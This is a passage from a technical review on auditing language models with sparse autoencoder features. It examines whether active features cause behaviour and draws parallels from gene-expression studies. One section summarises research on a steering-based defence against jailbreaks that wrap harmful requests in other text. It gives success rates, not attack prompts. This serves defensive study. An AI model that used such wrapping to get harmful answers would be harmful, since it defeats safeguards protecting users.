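The sample contained 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Most had a near-zero input score, a near-zero output score, or both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

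One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Another, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Its input score is 0, so the words that activate it most are not the ones it promotes.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. When Arad and colleagues steered hard with the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The score counts only the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, so it measures whether a feature directly produces the words associated with it. It will miss much of the effect that features in early layers can have through later computations.

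Arad and colleagues next tested whether features with high output scores are better for steering. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained about 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 promoted tokens.

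A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The filter raised the average score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares its filtered results with the lower SAE scores originally published with AxBench (0.19 and 0.14) rather than with its own unfiltered run. Some of the gain could come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer toward, since the filter removes a concept along with its feature.

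### Lists that steer well

Ranking features by covariation can still find ones that steer a model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four such rankings, including one by the difference in average activation between texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not. It steers with all the top features at once. On Llama-2-7B, steering with the features that had the largest differences raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 63% to 81%, and the success rate on a sentiment task from 38% to 60%.

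The order within these lists was less useful. As the researchers increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, performance at first rose, then levelled off or fell. They also tested 32 sets that kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random draw from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the strict top 100. That isn't strong evidence against the ranking, because a few random sets would probably do better by chance even if higher-ranked features were better on average, as Liu and colleagues assume they are.

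They attribute this to SAEs splitting one concept into several similar features, some of which rank high and others low. Adding features with decoder directions close to those of the top ones improved steering in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the original lists had missed some useful features, but not many.

The best evidence for covariation comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and each tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired. They dropped features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several of the sites, the features roughly matched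 the AxBench reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Asking the model to include the topic still worked better.

Jørgensen and Hansen then left out the output score and chose features using only activations and human tags. Performance fell only modestly. The chosen features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The researchers found this surprising.

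Two differences may explain why covariation worked here but did so badly in most of Guo and colleagues' tests. First, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a human tag, out of dictionaries of about 131,000. Second, the targets differed. A feature that fires throughout posts about baseball plausibly also makes words about baseball more likely, while the log-probability of one correct answer depends on many things besides its topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, which AxBench's creators had not done.

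This is a steering test, so an auditor who finds a baseball feature this way can expect that steering with it will make the model talk about baseball. The auditor would still need ablation or attribution to find out whether the feature caused a particular reply.

### More features in a wider dictionary

The number of active features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) ran 200 passages of general text through Gemma-2-2B and compared SAEs of seven sizes on the same layer, from 16,384 features to 1,048,576. As the dictionary grew, the number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose from 15,973 to 249,566 (15.6-fold), and the number above a fixed attribution threshold rose from 328 to 1,427 (4.35-fold).

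To set the threshold, they computed the average size of each feature's attribution in the smallest dictionary and took the 98th percentile. This puts 2% of the 16,384 features, or 328, above the threshold. They then applied the same threshold to the wider dictionaries. Because the choice of percentile fixed the starting count, only its growth in the wider dictionaries is a finding. As a share of firing features, those above the threshold fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%.

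The count can fall because a wider SAE splits one feature into several weaker ones, so a lower count doesn't show that most of the new features are useless. Suppose a feature for dogs has a score of 4, and a wider SAE replaces it with four features for different breeds, each with a score of 1. With a threshold of 2, the count falls from one to zero, although the total effect is unchanged. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this kind of splitting is why their count first dropped to 171 at a width of 65,536.

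The result also depends on the threshold. The criterion, set in advance, was that the count should grow less than tenfold for at least four of five thresholds. It did so for only three, which the paper reports as a failure. With a threshold ten times lower than the original, the count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of firing features. At 0.3 times the original threshold, it grew 12-fold. That is hard to reconcile with an appendix that gives growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter of the original to four times it.

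The SAEs in the main experiment all had about the same number of active features per token. In another family, where that number varied, the count above the threshold rose from 328 to 28,801. The attribution scores agreed much more closely with the effect of swapping in activations from other inputs (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the effect of zero-ablation (0.36).

In a separate check on 20 smaller SAEs, Sarkar and Deka compared how often a feature fires with whether it passes the attribution threshold. In three of four SAE designs, features that fired more often were less likely to pass (correlations from −0.70 to −0.10). In the fourth, which keeps only the largest activations, they were more likely to pass (correlation of 0.74). These results are about how often features fire rather than how strongly, but they are another case in which a simple measure of activity can be positively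 or negatively related to attribution, depending on the SAE.

An auditor who moves to a wider dictionary should expect to read through many more active features. In the main experiment, a smaller share of these features had high attribution, so ordering them well became more important.

### Raw activation on its own

Of these researchers, only Shu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues rank features by raw activation alone. The poor results for covariation don't necessarily apply to top-activation lists, because activation is one of the two factors in a feature's attribution and probe weight is not. The sets that Guo and colleagues chose by probe weight made the smallest edits, probably because many of those features rarely fired on the new prompts. A list of the features that fire most strongly on a text can't have that problem when they are tested on the same text.

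The good results for covariation don't apply to top-activation lists either. Jørgensen and Hansen found their features by comparing posts about a topic with posts about other things. A top-activation list for a single transcript involves no such comparison, so a feature that fires strongly on everything can rank first.

The direct evidence is thin, but in both studies another measure was more informative than activation strength. Activation strength was some guide to a feature's effect in Shu and colleagues' experiment, but zeroing the ten most active features lowered the model's score by only 8 percentage points, compared with 49 for the ten with the highest attribution. On OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity was more informative than its average level. None of these experiments ablates every active feature in a reply, one at a time, and compares the order of the effects with the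 order of the activations. Such an experiment would show how much the output's sensitivity varies between active features, and so how far an auditor can trust the order of a top-activation list.

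## What are the active features that do not drive the behaviour?

A bystander feature is active when a behaviour occurs but does not contribute to it. It is usually active for an ordinary reason, such as responding to a word in the reply or firing on nearly every text. An auditor who recognises the reason will read the feature's label more carefully and know what to test next. Few of the studies below test whether ablating their features changes the behaviour, so most of their examples are likely, not proven, bystanders.

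### Features that fire on words and formats

A feature that detects the word "wait" will fire when a model writes "Wait, let me check" while working through a maths problem. It will stay silent on most other text, so it looks like a reasoning feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how common such features are among those researchers would pick out as reasoning features.

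They used six open models and two collections of written-out reasoning, one on hard maths problems and one on general questions. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each collection and recorded every feature's maximum activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average on reasoning text} - \text{average on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

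This method ranks features by covariation, not by raw activation. They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. In the 14 main combinations, these features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

For each feature, the team then found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the start or adding a three-token phrase in the middle, and used the result from whichever way raised the activation most. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each top 100 responded.

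The threshold for a response was low, at a $d$ of 0.2, and taking the best of eight attempts made it easier to reach by luck. The share falls to between 23% and 66% if we count only large effects ($d$ of at least 0.8). In two older Gemma 2 models, roughly half of the features responded, but no more than 8% had a large effect.

Some features did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these, up to 20 from each main combination, using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They used it to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then to write ordinary passages meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. An ordinary passage counted as a false alarm if the feature reached half of its maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds,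 and none of the 248 features passed.

One of these features fired on a passage that began "Then, I needed to describe how attention mechanisms address this" and on advice to tourists about what they "first need" to do to reach some temple ruins. It seems to detect a way of setting out steps, whether or not anyone is reasoning.

A search this persistent might also find exceptions for a real reasoning feature if its activation depended somewhat on wording. The result is good evidence that no tested feature tracks reasoning regardless of phrasing, but weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning. Ma and colleagues also allow that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass the test alone.

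In one small steering test on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, each of the top three features was added at twice its maximum activation. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME (a maths competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the features cut accuracy on GPQA by about half or more. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Steering equally hard along a random direction might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

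The study also did not ablate any features while the model reasoned. It shows that "reasoning" is a bad label for these features, but not whether they affect the reply. A feature that detects "wait" might also make the model more likely to write "wait", and a model that has just written "wait" may go back and correct itself.

### Why SAEs learn word detectors

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues like "wait". Let the state during reasoning be

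$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue and $g$ is whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. Give an idealised SAE one feature for each direction, and let it choose the activations that minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their sizes. The best choice shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

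Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$, so the cue and the rest of the reasoning are equally large in the model's state. The SAE shrinks the cue's coordinate from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared size. The coordinates for the rest of the reasoning are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the SAE sets nearly all of them to zero and keeps only about 1% of their total squared size.

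Real SAEs don't have a perfect dictionary, and real reasoning may not be spread so evenly. The calculation shows how an SAE could favour cues, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Writing counterexamples for every feature on a list would take a long time. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a faster check that needs only gradients. They measure how strongly a feature's activation responds to a small change in each token up to the point where it fires, scale these responses to add up to one, and compute their entropy. The entropy ranges from 0 bits for a feature that depends on a single token to 7 bits for one that depends equally on all 128 tokens in the window.

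They repeated the token-insertion test on a DeepSeek model and compared features that responded strongly to the inserted tokens with features that did not respond. When one feature was drawn at random from each group, the unresponsive one had the higher entropy 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer. Entropy is therefore accurate enough to decide which features to check first, but it is wrong too often to tell which group any one feature belongs to.

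### Features with misleading labels

A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes when the feature fires. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with such features by several amounts in both directions, instead of by a single typical amount.

One of their features comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the replies that activate it most tend to open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 replies to each at every steering strength. For comparison with those strengths, the model's internal state at this layer has an average length of about 1,577.

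| Amount added along the feature | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Adding more of the feature made disclaimers rarer. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, they should have stayed at least as common. The model also began to write in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and words of this sort rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per hundred.

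The label fails to predict what happens when someone turns the feature up, but it is more accurate when the feature is suppressed. Suppression made disclaimers less common, as one would expect if the feature contributed to them. An auditor who had ablated the feature in an ordinary reply might have found that it was a cause of the disclaimer.

Most of the contemplative replies were also very repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short replies and repeated words or characters, flagged none of them. Anyone who uses steering to test a label therefore needs to read the replies or measure how varied their wording is.

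The change was cleaner on Gemma-2-2B-it. Moderately suppressing a disclaimer feature lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as before. Since every reply used "we" and 61% still had a disclaimer, most replies had both, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say that the collective voice replaces the disclaimer.

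They also screened all 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found no further coherent case. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths where its style changed.

### Features that read and features that write

Arad and colleagues found that few features both fire on a word and promote it in the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses the model's weights to estimate how many features promote any word.

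It counts a feature as writing words if the ten tokens its decoder direction promotes most are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if the promotion is concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B meet this standard.

The "quarter" depends heavily on the study's choice of thresholds. It set each of the three at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. One feature in eight would pass all three tests if the tests were unrelated, and half would if the tests always agreed. The true figure at that layer has to fall somewhere around or between these, regardless of how the features behave.

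The pattern across layers is more robust, because it barely changed when the study changed the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers promote output words, but more than half do in the last. Features that respond to particular input words become rarer in later layers and almost disappear after the first third of the model. An auditor who reads a list from an early layer of Llama should therefore expect many features that reflect what is in the prompt.

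Ablation confirmed that the word-writing features do what their weights suggest. The study paired each one with another feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, but promoted no coherent set of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the word-writing feature changed the score of the token it promotes most by more than removing the other feature did. This comparison favours word-writing features because it measures only that token.

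A feature that promotes no recognisable words can still matter, because later layers also read its output. The same study found features whose decoder directions strongly affect attention, which moves information between tokens. Some change which other tokens a token attends to, and others change how much attention a token receives. Ablating a feature of the first kind typically changed attention at that token at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched feature. Such a feature could determine which part of a prompt the model uses for its answer.

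An auditor can read a feature's promoted tokens in seconds. If they fit the behaviour, the feature is a good candidate for a direct cause. If they don't, the feature may have no effect on the behaviour or may act through later layers, and the auditor can only tell which by using attribution or ablation.

### Effects that change with the context

Averaging a feature's effect over many texts can make it seem not to drive the behaviour even when it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes value-like features, which are tied to fixed information, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. For example, a feature for Paris would be value-like, while one that helps the model copy the word that followed an earlier phrase would be pointer-like.

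If the right answers to two prompts are "apple" and "car", ablating a copying feature lowers the score of "apple" on the first prompt and "car" on the second. The feature helps with every answer, but over thousands of prompts with different answers, its average effect on the score of any one word is close to zero.

To see how common this is, the study ablated features of Gemma-2-2B one at a time across many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. It then checked whether each feature's effects pointed in the same direction every time. The study covered 239 pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task and SAE design in which it appeared. Only three had one consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the study looked for.

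Few value-like features also had effects in one consistent direction, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. But between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE design, had effects that varied in only a few ways. For example, ablating a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries after one prompt and the scores of other languages after another.

Diffuse effects can be large. When the study ablated these same features together in the test described earlier, accuracy fell by up to 82 percentage points. The study covers one layer of one small model, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, the result is another reason for auditors to measure a feature's effect on the reply the model gave in each transcript before averaging.

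### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some features fire so often that they are likely to appear on a list for any long text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features that fire on more than 90% of tokens. It also reports features that activate strongly on the marker that opens every text. Ranking features by their maximum activation over a transcript could put these marker features near the top every time, unless the auditor excludes the marker. Yet steering with them often changed the output in line with their labels, which were unrelated to the start of a text.

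These dense features reflect something in the model's own states, not just noise from training the SAE. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They took the model's states at one layer, removed every direction that the dense features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense ones.

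Sun and colleagues then looked for what that is, and found several roles:

- Some track position, such as how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some in early layers fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not on words like "the".
- Some in the last layer raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.
- Some affect how confident the model is in its next token, whatever that token is.
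- Some in the middle layers follow the current topic, and stand for different topics in different texts.

The evidence for these roles varies. For position and parts of speech, the evidence is correlational, which doesn't show that the model uses the features. For first letters, it comes from the decoder directions. The researchers tested the other two roles by intervening. Ablating certain confidence features changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than ablating randomly chosen features did, but ablating some others in the same group had hardly any effect.

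Features that follow the topic are especially hard to label. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge couldn't tell in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label built from a large corpus would therefore be little guide to what such a feature was doing in a particular transcript.

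These roles cover fewer than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

Dense features are easy to find by running the SAE on unrelated text and seeing which entries turn up again. It is harder to decide what to do with them. Some lists lower a feature's score according to its density, which hides dense features whether or not they affected the reply. This could hide a confidence feature, for example. If the feature multiplies all the token scores by the same positive factor, it can strengthen or weaken the model's preference for a flattering word over a neutral one, but can't reverse it. The feature would then be a reasonable explanation of how often the model flattered, but a poor one of why it preferred flattery.

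### A bystander to one behaviour can cause another

Whether an active feature helps explain the behaviour depends on the auditor's question, as with the French geography feature earlier. A feature that promotes every token beginning with P helps explain why the model outputs "Paris" rather than "Lyon", but not why it outputs "Paris" rather than "Prague".

Lin and colleagues describe a case where the features that looked irrelevant had the effect. They reproduced a published defence against jailbreaks, in which an attacker wraps a harmful request in other text to get the model to answer it. The defence finds the features whose activation on the request changes most when the wrapping is added, then steers with them. It selected 25 features, of which 21 fired almost only on the first token of an unwrapped request and four responded to content. Lin and colleagues steered with each group on 404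 harmful requests, wrapped in a format the defence had not seen before.

| Steering | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% |
| The 21 position features | 91.1% |
| The 4 content features | 50.4% |
| A random direction, as strong as for the 21 | 63.0% |

An auditor who chose features by what they respond to would have kept the four and discarded the 21. Part of the gain came from steering itself, since even a random direction helped. The position features helped far more than a random direction, although they show no sign of detecting harm. They were inactive on wrapped requests, so their success shows that steering with them can make the model refuse, but not that they contributed when the model resisted attacks without steering.

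Ablating a feature on its own can also make it seem not to drive the behaviour when other features can compensate for it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested Qwen's disclaimer feature and two others, labelled as concerning philosophy of mind and wonder. Suppressing any one of them by 500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three by that amount, 7 of 72 replies kept the layout of an answer but filled it with meaningless codes, such as a soup recipe that listed its ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

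Suppressing three features moves the state nearly twice as far as suppressing one, but distance alone does not seem to explain the codes. Five other sets of three, matched for distance, produced no such codes in 360 replies, although they damaged the text in other ways. Random directions that moved the state about as far produced them in 6 of 2,400 replies. The three features therefore seem to have a joint effect that none of them has alone. They were also listed for their link to introspective questions, and nothing in their labels would lead an auditor to connect them with a soup recipe.

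## What did biologists find when they compared gene expression with gene function?

In the early 2000s, biologists had a problem like the auditor's. They could measure how active every gene in a cell was, and they often assumed that the genes a cell switches on under stress are the ones it needs to survive that stress. To test this, they deleted thousands of genes one at a time and checked which deletions harmed the cell, which was a more thorough test than any of the feature experiments described so far.

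### Measuring a gene's activity and its effect

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and building a protein from the copy. The amount of mRNA is the gene's expression, and a difference in this amount between two conditions is differential expression. If a condition raises a gene's expression, biologists say that the condition induces the gene.

To measure a gene's effect, researchers delete it and see how well the cell grows. Giaever, Chu and colleagues did this for yeast in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (2002). They deleted 5,916 genes, one per strain, and replaced each with DNA containing two 20-letter barcodes unique to that strain. They grew the strains together in one flask. If growth depends on a gene, the strain without it becomes rarer, and so do its barcodes. A single experiment can therefore rank thousands of genes by their effect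 on growth, much as one could rank features by zero-ablating them one at a time. About 19% of the genes were essential even in a rich medium, so the tests of growth under stress covered only the others.

### Yeast genes that respond to stress

Giaever and colleagues expected that if a condition increases a gene's expression, yeast would need that gene to grow well in that condition. They compared their results with earlier measurements of gene expression in four conditions.

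| Condition | Share of induced genes needed for the best growth |
|---|---|
| Galactose as the sugar | under 7% |
| Alkaline medium (pH 8) | 3.0% |
| High salt | 0.88% |
| High sorbitol | 0.34% |

The study doesn't compare these shares with chance, but a rough check is possible from its other numbers. Of about 4,750 strains, 128 (2.7%) were unusually sensitive to alkali and 62 (1.3%) to salt, so picking genes at random would have found needed genes about as often as picking induced ones.

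Galactose was a partial exception. Six genes were both induced and needed, and five of them belong to the well-known set that yeast uses to take up and digest galactose. The list of induced genes contained the right pathway, but more than 93% of the list was other genes.

The comparison had two weaknesses. The expression data came from other laboratories' experiments, so the conditions may not have matched exactly. Some of the genes most likely to matter in high salt also went untested. The collection lacked the genes for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell, because these genes are near-copies of one another and the automated method could not target them separately.

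Birrell, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Transcriptional response of Saccharomyces cerevisiae to DNA-damaging agents*, avoided the mismatch by measuring gene expression and gene function under identical conditions. They treated yeast with four agents that damage DNA and identified the 100 genes whose deletion made cells most sensitive to each. They then counted how many of these protective genes had at least doubled in expression. The table sums their counts across the four times they measured expression, so a gene can be counted more than once.

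| Agent | Protective genes found among induced genes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ionizing radiation | 29 | 28.0 |
| Ultraviolet light | 13 | 17.7 |
| Cisplatin | 3 | 11.4 |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 11 | 15.1 |

Induced genes were no more likely than others to be protective. Earlier researchers had taken the presence of some DNA repair genes among the induced genes as a sign that induction protects the cell. But yeast has about 150 DNA repair genes, so Birrell and colleagues point out that any list of 200 genes should contain about five of them by chance.

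Radiation induces RAD54, one of these repair genes, but cells don't need the induction to survive radiation. Deleting the gene made cells very sensitive to radiation, yet when earlier researchers removed only the stretch of DNA responsible for the induction, the cells survived just as well as before. Birrell and colleagues suggest that cells already have enough repair protein, since DNA also breaks during ordinary growth.

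Zero-ablating a feature is like deleting RAD54, while resetting its activation to the usual level is like blocking the gene's induction. An auditor could find that a feature's activation rises during a behaviour and that zeroing it stops the behaviour, even if the rise itself had no effect.

### Preparing for the next stress

A possible explanation is that induced genes protect the cell against the next stress instead of the present one. Berry, Guan and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Multiple Means to the Same End* by exposing yeast to mild salt, mild heat or the chemical DTT, and then to a severe dose of hydrogen peroxide. More than 80% of these cells survived the severe dose, compared with fewer than 15% of cells that had no earlier exposure.

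About 24% of the genes that cells needed for this protection after salt or heat were induced by the mild stress, only slightly more than chance would give. After DTT, the needed genes were more likely than others to have become less active. Most induced genes played no part in surviving the hydrogen peroxide. (The 24% is the share of needed genes that were induced, so it is not comparable with the percentages from Giaever and colleagues, which are shares of induced genes that were needed.)

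Which genes the cells needed also depended on which mild stress they had been given. Of 841 genes that mattered after at least one mild stress, only 28 mattered after all three. CTT1, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, was the most important gene after salt, but cells did not need it after heat or DTT. All three stresses raised its mRNA, but the protein built up substantially only after salt. A ranking by mRNA would therefore have included CTT1 in all three cases, although cells needed it only after salt.

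### Changes in bacteria

Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues (2013) ran a larger comparison in *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*. They grew the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* in 15 conditions, and measured gene expression and the effect of disrupting genes in cultures started at the same time. They had both measurements for 3,247 genes.

The biologists used growth on lactate as the reference and compared the other 14 conditions with it. If the bacterium raised a gene's expression when it needed that gene more, a rise in expression should go with worse growth in the strain that lacks the gene, giving a strongly negative correlation. The measured correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.11.

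In every comparison, at least 60% of the genes whose expression changed fourfold or more had little effect on growth in either condition. When a gene mattered in only one of two conditions, its expression usually changed in the expected direction, but there were many exceptions. For example, the bacterium needed 22 genes only under copper stress, but the expression of 12 of them fell under that stress.

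Genes for making amino acids were the main exception. They made up about half of the genes with a known function whose expression closely followed the bacterium's need for them. An expression list can therefore work well for one kind of gene and badly for most others.

### Ranking by level instead of change

All of these studies rank genes by how much their expression changes, which is like ranking features by how much their activation changes. A top-activation list instead ranks features by how active they are. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* (Price, Wetmore and colleagues, 2016) is the closest biological test of ranking by level, and its results are more favourable.

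Biologists compared how much of each protein *E. coli* makes while growing on glucose with how well it grows when the protein's gene is disrupted. They classified 630 proteins as affecting growth and 2,944 as having no measurable effect. The median protein in the first group made up 205 parts per million of the cell's protein production, compared with 13 in the second. A cutoff at 13 parts per million would remove half of the second group but only about 5% of the first.

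Highly expressed proteins were also more likely to affect growth. Roughly half of those made at more than 200 parts per million did, compared with 18% of all the proteins the biologists classified. But someone reading down a list ranked by expression would still find many proteins with no measurable effect. Such proteins made up 31% of production, and two of them, which form pores in the cell's outer membrane, accounted for 3.5%.

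The gene results may not be a good precedent for features, because useless protein slows a bacterium's growth. If it makes up 1% of the bacterium's total protein, growth slows by about 1% to 2%, so natural selection tends to remove large amounts of waste. A strong activation that later layers don't use does not harm a language model in a comparable way.

### Causes and effects in people

Researchers can use inherited differences to study what genes do in people, since they can't delete people's genes to see what happens. In *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome* (2021), Porcu, Sadler and colleagues first measured how closely each gene's expression correlated with traits such as body mass index (BMI), using blood samples from about 2,100 people in three general population studies.

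They then used Mendelian randomization to estimate both the effect of gene expression on BMI and the effect of BMI on gene expression. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so having a variant that raises BMI is a little like being assigned to the high-BMI group of a trial. If people with such variants also express a gene differently, BMI probably affects the gene's expression, provided the variants don't affect that expression by another route.

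For all nine traits compared, a gene's observed correlation with the trait was weakly related to the trait's estimated effect on the gene, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.13, or 0.09 to 0.38 after correcting for measurement error. It was almost unrelated to the gene's estimated effect on the trait (0 to 0.03).

Porcu and colleagues also estimated what accounts for the observed correlations of the more strongly correlated genes.

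| Trait | Other factors that affect both | Effect of the trait on expression | Effect of expression on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Triglycerides | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| HDL cholesterol | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The paper's title is therefore right about which causal direction is stronger, but most of the correlation came from confounders, such as age and sex, that affect both expression and the trait. The omitted-variable term in Guo and colleagues' theorem captures the same problem, where a probe attributes one feature's effect to another.

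The 0% is an average, so individual genes can still affect a trait. For example, the study found that expression of FDFT1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, both affects triglycerides and is affected by them. The data also come mainly from blood. Many diseases arise in other tissues, such as the pancreas or brain, and the genes that cause them might not stand out in a blood sample.

A test in mice supported the idea that triglycerides affect gene expression. Porcu and colleagues compared how much a high-fat diet changed triglycerides and gene expression in different strains. The genes whose changes in expression most closely matched the changes in triglycerides included more genes than expected that triglycerides seem to affect in people, but no more than expected that seem to affect triglycerides.

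### Why active genes are often not needed

A cell may express a gene it doesn't currently need so that it is ready if its surroundings change. *E. coli*, for example, makes proteins for digesting nutrients that are absent, and in the 2016 study Price and colleagues estimate that at least 13% of its protein is on standby in this way. Readiness is a poor explanation for changes in the wrong direction, because a cell that keeps some of a protein in reserve should still make less of it when the need falls. In *Shewanella*, the 2013 study found no significant tendency for expression to fall when a gene was harmful. A search for signs that the bacterium uses one condition to anticipate another found only two candidates among 203 pairs of conditions.

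*Shewanella* has 4,467 protein-coding genes but only 243 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Many genes must therefore share regulators and respond to signals that have little to do with their own function. About 10% of the genes with expression data seem to follow the growth rate. Price and colleagues think this indirect control is the main reason for the mismatch between expression and function, but they say they have more evidence against the alternatives than for this explanation.

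If two genes do the same job, deleting either one may have no effect. *E. coli* makes plenty of two enzymes that remove a toxic by-product of using oxygen. Losing one has no measurable effect on growth, but a strain that lacks both can't grow on glucose in air. This kind of redundancy accounts for about 28% of the apparently useless protein among the most highly expressed proteins. It doesn't seem to explain the results in *Shewanella*, where expression matched need about equally badly whether or not a gene had a similar copy.

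Mattenberger, Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues (2016), in *The Phenotypic Plasticity of Duplicated Genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, found that stress changed the expression of 37% of duplicated yeast genes, averaged over five conditions, compared with 27% of genes without a duplicate. Typically, one copy responded while the other stayed steady. But the duplicates that responded contributed more to growth than those that did not, so their response was not just noise.

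Some genes change expression in response to a condition without causing it. High triglycerides, for example, change the expression of several genes that control cholesterol. These genes would appear on a list of expression differences between people with high and low triglycerides even if none of them had caused the difference in triglycerides. Similarly, agents that damage DNA also damage other parts of the cell, and may set off a general stress response unrelated to DNA repair.

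### Evidence that expression can point to function

Gaikani, Stolar and colleagues (2024) write in *From beer to breadboards*, a review Giaever co-wrote, that numerous studies have supported the original yeast result. But other results suggest the opposite.

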